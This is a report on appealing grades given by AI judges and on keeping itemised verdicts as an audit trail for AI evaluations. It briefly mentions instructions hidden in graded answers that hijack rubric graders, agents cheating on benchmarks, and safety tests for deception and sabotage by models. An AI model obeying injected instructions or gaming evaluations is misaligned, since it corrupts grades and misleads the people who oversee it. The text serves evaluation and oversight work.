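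A group of Texas school districts sued to stop the state from publishing its 2024 school ratings, partly because they distrusted the automated scoring engine. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals ruled against them in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). The state's experts had defended automated scoring in detail, while the districts offered only school administrators' doubts about unexpected results. Chief Justice Scott Brister added that rescoring can show whether the engine and a human agreed, but not necessarily which was right.

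An itemised report would weaken that last objection when the AI judge has made a factual error, since anyone can check its rationale against the answer. Appeals upheld on those grounds would be confirmed errors rather than disagreements.

### Designing an appeal procedure

The table sketches a procedure for a university that uses an AI judge. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Challenge | Who decides | What they see first | Which other scripts to recheck |
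|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | No decision needed | – | None |
| Factual slip | A trained member of staff | The verdict, its rationale and the passage the student cites | A sample of verdicts on that criterion |
| Application of a criterion | An expert in the subject | The criterion and the script, without the verdict | All affected scripts, if the judge misread the criterion |
| The criterion itself | The examiner who set it | The criterion and the objection | All scripts, on that criterion |
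| Fresh grading | A second examiner | The script and the rubric, without any earlier grade | None, unless several gradings differ in the same direction |

In Germany, the original examiners would also have to reconsider the grade themselves.

Students should be able to appeal directly. In Texas, the appeal has to come from the district, which has its own interest in the result because the scores affect its rating. The rules of IOAI (2025), an international olympiad in artificial intelligence, require the team leader to submit every appeal. An intermediary can filter out hopeless cases but may also not want to pursue a good one.

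The university should give every student the rubric, the full itemised report and a note of what the AI and the human examiner each did, without waiting for a complaint. This makes it harder to reuse exam questions, and the note may prompt appeals. *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026) cites studies in South Africa and South Korea in which students often distrusted AI as a grader. But if the university hides the AI's role, students can't raise the question that Dickinson considers decisive.

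The second grader should usually not see the first verdict. Nagl cites research in which second graders drifted towards a grade they had already seen. Wonkhe describes an experiment closer to an appeal, in which 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed a piece of student work with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22% further from the right one if the original was attributed to an AI instead of a colleague, but the attribution made no difference when the mark was too generous. Most students appeal because they think a mark is too harsh, the case in which the AI label made corrections less accurate. Appeals over factual slips are an exception, because the reviewer has to see the rationale to check whether it is false.

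Whether one successful appeal should lead to a wider review depends on what caused the error. If the judge overlooked a sentence in one script, correcting that script and checking a sample of others may be enough. If the judge added a requirement to a criterion, it probably did so for other students too, including those who never appealed. If the criterion itself was faulty, Nagl's rule is to issue a new version and regrade every script on the changed criterion, because the same standard has to apply to everyone. Similarly, the Texas agency says that if its engine stops matching human scorers well enough, it pauses and reprograms the engine and rescores all affected answers.

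An itemised report can make such a review much faster. Suppose 300 scripts take 20 minutes each to grade, or 100 hours in total, and the judge has added a requirement to one criterion and marked that criterion "not met" on 120 scripts. Rechecking the criterion on those 120 scripts, at five minutes each, takes 10 hours. With holistic scores, nobody could tell which scripts the error had affected, so the university would have to regrade all 300.

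The decision on an appeal should come before the grade takes effect, or the university should suspend consequences such as a remedial class until the decision is made. The olympiad sets short filing deadlines, and for team rounds it accepts appeals only until one hour after the round ends. Those deadlines suit a contest that lasts a few days, but a student who has to reread an essay and twenty verdicts needs longer.

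### Gaming and AI-written appeals

If a grade can rise on appeal but never fall, every student has a reason to appeal. Suppose the original grade and the second grade each differ from the right one by an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the student keeps the higher grade. If everyone appeals, the average grade ends up too high by

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\,\sigma$$

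If an appeal reruns the judge and keeps the higher of the two grades, students who appeal gain marks for the same work. The average gain is about 2.3 marks out of 100 if the grades are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. This policy also disadvantages students who trust the first grade and don't appeal.

Letting grades fall removes this advantage but may discourage students with good cases from appealing. One compromise lets a student dispute a single verdict without putting the others at risk. A fresh grading, however, replaces the old grade whether it is higher or lower. The nursing student could then contest the feeding verdict safely, but would risk dropping from 8 points to 5 if they asked for a fresh grading. This compromise is hard to defend for a professional exam, because an examiner who noticed the unsafe dose while checking the feeding verdict would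 have to ignore it.

AI makes it easy for students to contest every part of a grade. Boymal (2025), in *What happens when AI writes the appeal*, describes a polite email in which a student defended their work in detail on every criterion of the rubric, perhaps with AI help. An itemised report makes such appeals easier to write because it gives a reason for each lost point, which the student can argue against. If 300 students each dispute ten verdicts and a reviewer spends five minutes on each, the appeals would take 250 hours. That is two and a half times as long as grading all the scripts by hand in the earlier example, so the appeals would cancel any saving from AI grading.

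Boymal suggests combining analytic criteria with holistic ones, which are harder to optimise for. Adding holistic criteria would also make real grading errors harder to demonstrate. Boymal also suggests asking students to explain what they learned as well as why they disagree with the grade. This may improve teaching, but a student whose answer the judge misread shouldn't have to reflect on it before getting the points.

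A better filter is to require that each objection include a passage from the script and a one-sentence reason why it settles the criterion. Software can confirm that the passage exists and return objections without one. Objections to the criterion itself, or to a penalty for something the student did not write, would need a different form. A refundable fee would also discourage weak appeals, but experience in Texas suggests it would discourage poorer families most.

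AI help is not a reason to reject an appeal. If a student objects that the AI judge missed "38 °C" and the answer contains it, the objection is correct whoever wrote it. A chatbot may also help students who have no confident parent or tutor to argue for them. Persuasive writing is a bigger problem in disputes about how to apply a criterion, which is another reason for the expert to decide before reading the student's argument.

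A person should decide whether a passage cited in an appeal earns the point. Boymal expects some universities to use AI systems to evaluate AI-written appeals, but someone who wants a particular result could hide instructions to the system in the appeal. Nagl cites tests of rubric-based graders in which instructions hidden in the graded answer succeeded in 56.9% of attacks on average.

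## Itemised verdicts as an audit trail for AI systems

When an AI judge wrongly grades another AI model, the people affected, such as doctors at a hospital that buys the model, usually never see the verdict, so they can't appeal it as a student can appeal a grade. Nobody finds the error unless someone rechecks the stored records. These records form an audit trail if someone other than the original grader can use them to reconstruct and recheck a decision.

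### Where verdicts affect decisions

In training, verdicts determine which answers a model learns to give and help the developer decide which version to keep. Rao and Callison-Burch used an AI judge's verdicts to train a small model on prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each. On 81 validation prompts, the model's average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. They could see from the separate verdicts that style, phrasing and format had improved most, while the model still failed some criteria about content and facts.

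They then had a second judge, GPT-5.4 mini, grade the model before and after training. The gain was only 0.023, which could be due to chance. But the models had written new answers for this test, so the smaller gain could come from the judge or from the answers. If the second judge had graded the stored answers, only the judge would have changed. Usually only the developer can run that version of the test, because nobody else has the answers from a training run.

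Judges that leave less to check can run faster, which gives developers a reason to choose them. Xie and colleagues built a judge that reads a small model's internal activations and returns the probability that an answer meets a criterion, with no quote or written rationale for an auditor to check. A science model trained with this judge reached a rubric score of 0.643, compared with 0.594 for one trained with a larger judge that generated its verdicts as text. The larger judge also took 10.7 times as long to run.

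Verdicts in capability evaluations influence which model a customer buys and whether a developer adds safeguards. RAND, a US research organisation, uses automated graders for such evaluations. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five grading methods on four sets of outputs that experts had already graded. The table shows the average error as a share of the grading scale, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

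| Outputs graded | How the researchers split the rubric | Whole rubric in one call | Split rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | A model generated weighted criteria | 0.134 | 0.136 |
| Replies to harmful requests | A model generated weighted criteria | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| Biology answers | One verdict per item | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| AI agents' attempts to order DNA | One verdict per item | 0.038 | 0.086 |

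Splitting the rubric never helped GPT-4.1, and on harmful requests it more than doubled the error. The differences on essays and biology answers are within the margin of error, and GPT-4.1 mini did slightly better on biology with separate items. Dev and colleagues suspect that the generated criteria were overfitted to the synthetic examples used to set their weights, so the result doesn't show that itemising always reduces accuracy. The judge models are also all old by now. Still, an evaluator may have to choose between the more accurate grade and the one that is easier to audit. Publishing separate verdicts beside a score from a single overall call would not avoid that choice, because the score would not come from those verdicts.

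Safety evaluations test what a model tends to do, and their results can affect whether a developer releases it. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, tests for behaviour such as deception and cooperation with harmful requests. One model, called the auditor, invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anyone with the transcripts can recheck the judge's scores, but for an unreleased model, usually only the developer and outsiders it gives access to have them.

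Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 built-in dimensions, each scored from 1 to 10. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains that the judge's justification ties each claim to a numbered message, so a reader who doubts a score knows where to look. A message number is less precise than a verbatim quote, since one message can be long. Some dimensions grade the test itself, such as whether the scenario was realistic and whether the model noticed it was being tested. Meridian Labs advises reading those scores first, because a failed test reveals little about the model.

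Evaluators also use AI to review transcripts from tests that have already produced a score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses it to look for cheating by agents, which could invalidate a benchmark result. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, there were too many transcripts for people to read them all. The evaluator that ran the test can recheck the AI's flags, and so can others if it shares the transcripts.

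Such reviewers need testing too. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* includes a step for comparing a subset of results with known correct answers. According to Meridian Labs, Scout can make this comparison separately for each label, such as deception or a misconfigured test. Apollo Research (2026) had 16 models rate the severity of failures in 2,904 transcripts of coding agents and found that some were consistently stricter than others. If a score of 7 triggers a human review, replacing the judge can change which transcripts people see, even if the agents' behaviour stays the same.

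### What the record has to contain

The table lists what another party needs, using the wrong dose verdict on the reply to the feverish baby's parent.

| Part of the record | What someone else can do with it |
|---|---|
| The complete graded output | Find "2.5 ml", although the judge quoted nothing |
| Rubric version and hash | Confirm which wording of the dose criterion the judge applied |
| Judge model and exact version | Tell a change in the chatbot from a change in the judge |
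| Full prompt | See whether the judge also read a reference answer or a label naming the chatbot |
| Settings and software versions | Run the judge again under the same conditions |
| Raw response | Check that the software correctly recorded "does not apply" |
| Location of each quote | Go straight to the passage and read around it |
| All repeated runs | See whether the verdict varied and whether anyone discarded a run |
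| Human overrides, with name and reason | Distinguish the judge's verdict from the reviewer's correction |
| Code that computes the total | Reproduce 8/9, and 5/9 after the correction |

A published description rarely contains all this. Liu and colleagues examined 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. Missing numerical settings accounted for about a quarter of the gaps.

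Software can save most of the record automatically. Inspect, UK AISI's open-source framework for running evaluations, stores each input, output and score along with the model and the settings. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes a function for correcting a score that keeps the old value, records who changed it and why, and recalculates the overall results. By default, Inspect saves the raw requests and responses for only the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, so an evaluator who wants the raw response behind every verdict has to change this setting before the run.

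Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric framework preserves each judge's reasoning when several judges grade together. It also saves a summary of the run with selected settings and the random seed. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that this summary omits some prompts, models and grading options, so reconstructing a run exactly also requires keeping the code and inputs.

### A clinical benchmark with a detailed record

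*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), a benchmark released in November, provides an unusually full audit trail. AI agents search the medical literature to answer 65 questions, and a judge compares their answers with recent Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence. The benchmark records the judge model, its configuration, and the versions of the prompt, rubric and scoring code with every score.

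Before grading, Gumus sent every criterion to the judge with an empty answer. The judge should have marked all of them "not met", but on 14 of 30 questions it marked the criterion that penalises refusing to answer as "met". Gumus reworded the criterion to require an explicit refusal, and all 745 criteria then passed. This test takes one call per criterion and needs no human labels.

The empty-reply test has to allow for how the rubric expresses faults. Under the convention of Gunjal and colleagues, the dose criterion for the fever reply would award 3 of 12 points for not giving a dose without first asking the baby's weight, so an empty reply would rightly score 0.25. The test also covers only one unusual input. In the main runs, the judge still wrongly applied the reworded refusal penalty nine times, always to agents that had run out of messages and left an unfinished line. Gumus found these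 mistakes by looking at the cases behind the penalty.

The separate verdicts also helped explain why two judges ranked the agents differently. Where agents could find the Cochrane review itself, the two judges agreed on 94% of 8,047 verdicts. No pair of agents had a clear winner under the first judge, but three pairs did under the second. Most of the disagreement came from one criterion, a penalty for citing an irrelevant source. On a set of 169 answers, the second judge applied it to 43% and the first to 1%. Without that penalty, no pair had a clear winner under either judge.

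The rationales suggest a likely cause. The first judge applied the penalty to 29 answers, and for 18 of them it noted in its explanation that the answer had described the source as indirect or as background. The criterion doesn't specify whether a source counts as irrelevant when the answer openly describes it as indirect. Holistic scores from the two judges would have shown that the second was harsher, but not that one ambiguous criterion accounted for most of the difference.

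Even this record omits the version of Ollama, the program that ran the models, which updated itself during the study. One update changed a default setting that affects how randomly a model chooses words, so a follow-up experiment that gave agents more messages also used a different setting from the original run. Gumus did not measure the effect of that change.

### Replaying a decision and checking it

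A record of verdicts can let someone reproduce a result without showing whether the result was right. Gumus recalculated the agents' average scores from the stored verdicts and matched the reported figures exactly, which rules out an arithmetic mistake. But no physician has graded any of the answers yet, so nobody knows how often the verdicts agree with a physician's. To find out, Gumus has set aside 52 answers for physicians to grade without seeing the judges' verdicts.

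A replay can return the same verdict without showing that the judge is consistent or correct. Autorubric can store responses and reuse them for identical requests, which saves money but guarantees the same verdict. Even a fresh run may repeat the judge's original mistake.

An auditor can also check a verdict without rerunning the judge. Xie and colleagues point out that reproducing a commercial judge's results depends on access to a fixed version of the model. If the vendor withdraws that version, the fever reply and the criterion would still be enough to show that the dose verdict was wrong. The graded output and the exact criterion are therefore the most important parts of the record to keep if storage is limited.

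### Applying a corrected criterion to past outputs

When a criterion turns out to be faulty, an evaluator with itemised records can correct its effect on old grades without grading everything again. Suppose a developer has stored 10,000 replies about feverish babies, each graded on the five criteria. A paediatrician notices that the judge credits any reply that gives a fever threshold, even one that gives 39 °C. The developer can then:

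1. reword the criterion as "Gives 38 °C as the fever threshold" and save the rubric as a new version with its own hash;
2. find the replies that met the old criterion, say 6,000;
3. have the judge grade those replies again on the new criterion only;
4. recalculate the totals with code and keep the old verdicts beside the new ones.

The reply with "38 °C or more" keeps its points. A reply that earned all 9 points but gave 39 °C loses 2, and its score falls from 1.00 to 0.78. The other 4,000 replies don't need new verdicts, because a reply with no threshold can't contain the right one. Some of them may have been wrongly marked "does not apply", so the developer should check a random sample.

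The amount of new grading depends on the change:

| Change | New verdicts needed |
|---|---|
| The penalty for the dose rises from 3 points to 5 | None |
| The threshold criterion becomes stricter | 6,000 |
| A new criterion asks whether the reply says when to call an ambulance | 10,000 |
| A new judge replaces the old one | 50,000 |

With the larger penalty and correct verdicts, the reply to the parent would score 3/9, or 0.33, and the developer can calculate this without calling a model. If the developer had kept only holistic scores, it could not make any of these corrections, because no part of a 0.89 corresponds to the threshold. If it had also kept the replies, it could have the judge score all 10,000 again. But the new scores would also reflect the judge's ordinary variation between runs, so the developer could not tell how much of a change came from the new criterion.

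Inspect supports this kind of regrading. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes how an evaluator can apply a new scorer to stored outputs without running the tested model again. By default, Inspect adds the new scores alongside the old ones, but the evaluator can choose to overwrite the old scores. Meridian Labs adds that anyone who changes a rubric while comparing models must regrade all of them with the new version.

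If the judge originally graded all five criteria in one call, regrading a reworded criterion alone changes the grading conditions as well as the wording. The developer can measure the effect of this change in conditions by regrading a few unchanged criteria alone and counting how many verdicts differ. If the old verdicts served as training rewards, regrading can reveal how many were wrong, but the model has already learned from them. Removing their effect requires more training or a return to an earlier version of the model.

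### What outside auditors receive

How much an outside auditor can establish depends on what the developer hands over.

| The auditor receives | The auditor can establish |
|---|---|
| Total scores | Whether the reported results meet a stated threshold |
| Totals and the rubric | What the evaluation did not test |
| Outputs and itemised verdicts | Whether particular verdicts are right and whether another judge agrees |
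| Access to the model as well | Whether the stored outputs are typical of what it does |

Gumus published the code, questions, rubrics and most transcripts, so anyone can recheck most of the verdicts. The files for 13 questions will stay private until the physicians finish grading, but Gumus published a hash of each file so that readers can later confirm that nothing changed. Dev and colleagues released their code but withheld the biology rubrics because they contain sensitive information. Outsiders can therefore inspect how RAND's graders work but can't recheck the biology verdicts, where a mistake might matter most.

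AI companies can also give one reviewer more than they publish. In a 2025 report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 committing sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report with access to redacted and unredacted drafts and other materials. It found that the public version accurately indicated its redactions and that they were justified on balance. With this kind of access, a reviewer can test the company's argument and check whether the redactions hide anything decisive. To recheck an AI judge's verdicts, the reviewer would also need the transcripts, the rubric and the itemised scores.

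A company that tests its own unreleased model with an independent tool still has the transcripts and decides who sees them. For example, Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the tool's results as neutral, but Petri saves its logs wherever the user runs it.

For readers who will never see the records, a developer could at least publish the judge's name and version, how many verdicts people checked, how they selected those verdicts and how many of them were wrong.

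### Weak points in the trail

A complete log helps only if someone reads it, even where the law requires an organisation to keep one. A full Petri run covers more than 170 scenarios and 38 dimensions, producing about 6,500 scores on conversations of up to 30 turns. Anthropic designed the scores to direct people to the most concerning transcripts. People who read only those will find false alarms but not the cases the judge missed. Petri's judge writes a justification only for scores above 1, so if it overlooks a deception and gives it a 1, there is no written reasoning to check. Evaluators therefore also need to read a random sample of low-scoring transcripts.

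The company under audit may also control the records. Inspect's correction function preserves a score's history, which protects against confusion, but anyone who has the log file can edit it directly to hide a result. Gumus offers a partial remedy by printing a hash of the list of 52 answers in the paper before any physician grades them. A company could similarly send an outside body a hash of each log as soon as a run ends. Any later change would then be detectable, but the company could still leave out an unfavourable run. To prevent that, it would have to register each run before starting it.

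Privacy can prevent an auditor from seeing even accurate records. Transcripts from a hospital contain details about patients, and removing those details may also remove the evidence for a verdict. If someone deletes the baby's age from the parent's question, an auditor can't tell whether the advice was suitable. One solution is for the hospital to let the auditor test the judge on the hospital's computers, so the records stay there. This could be practical because all 940 of Gumus's agent runs, including the grading, took about 35 hours on one laptop.

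When the judge and the tested model come from the same family, the judge may favour answers that resemble its own. Gumus therefore never used a tested model as a judge and brought in judges from other families. With stored transcripts, others can easily do the same by having a rival company's model grade the same conversations. However, judges from different companies often share errors on vague criteria.

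### When reviewers cannot check the output

An AI system may produce a proof, a chemical design or a large program that no available reviewer understands well enough to judge. In that case, no one available can check the verdict, even with a complete record. A reviewer who approves the verdict anyway adds no evidence that it is correct, so the entry should be marked "not independently checked" instead of "approved".

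The trail remains useful for checks that don't require understanding the whole output. Software can test whether a program runs or whether an agent retrieved the sources it cites. Gumus gave the citation check to software because, in a pilot, the judge missed some invented citations and flagged some real ones as invented. The software found 10 answers with a citation that matched no source the agent had retrieved. Gumus compared these with the logs and, without needing to know whether the medical conclusions were right, established that eight were typing errors in the reference numbers of sources the agent had retrieved.

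A reviewer can also use the itemised verdicts to find a step on which judges disagree and ask a specialist about that step alone. This may be feasible even if nobody can assess the entire output, but it would miss errors that all the judges share.

The trail also lets someone reopen a verdict. All 12 experts in the EduPanel study missed the error about when DNA replicates. With the video, the criterion and their scores on file, a biologist could correct every affected grade years later. A better judge or a new experiment might also settle a verdict that nobody can check today, and the record would identify the other outputs that the same judge had approved on the same criterion. Such a correction may come too late to prevent harm. If a wrong verdict could cause serious damage, the developer has to decide whether to act before anyone can check it, and the trail can only document what the developer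 knew at the time.
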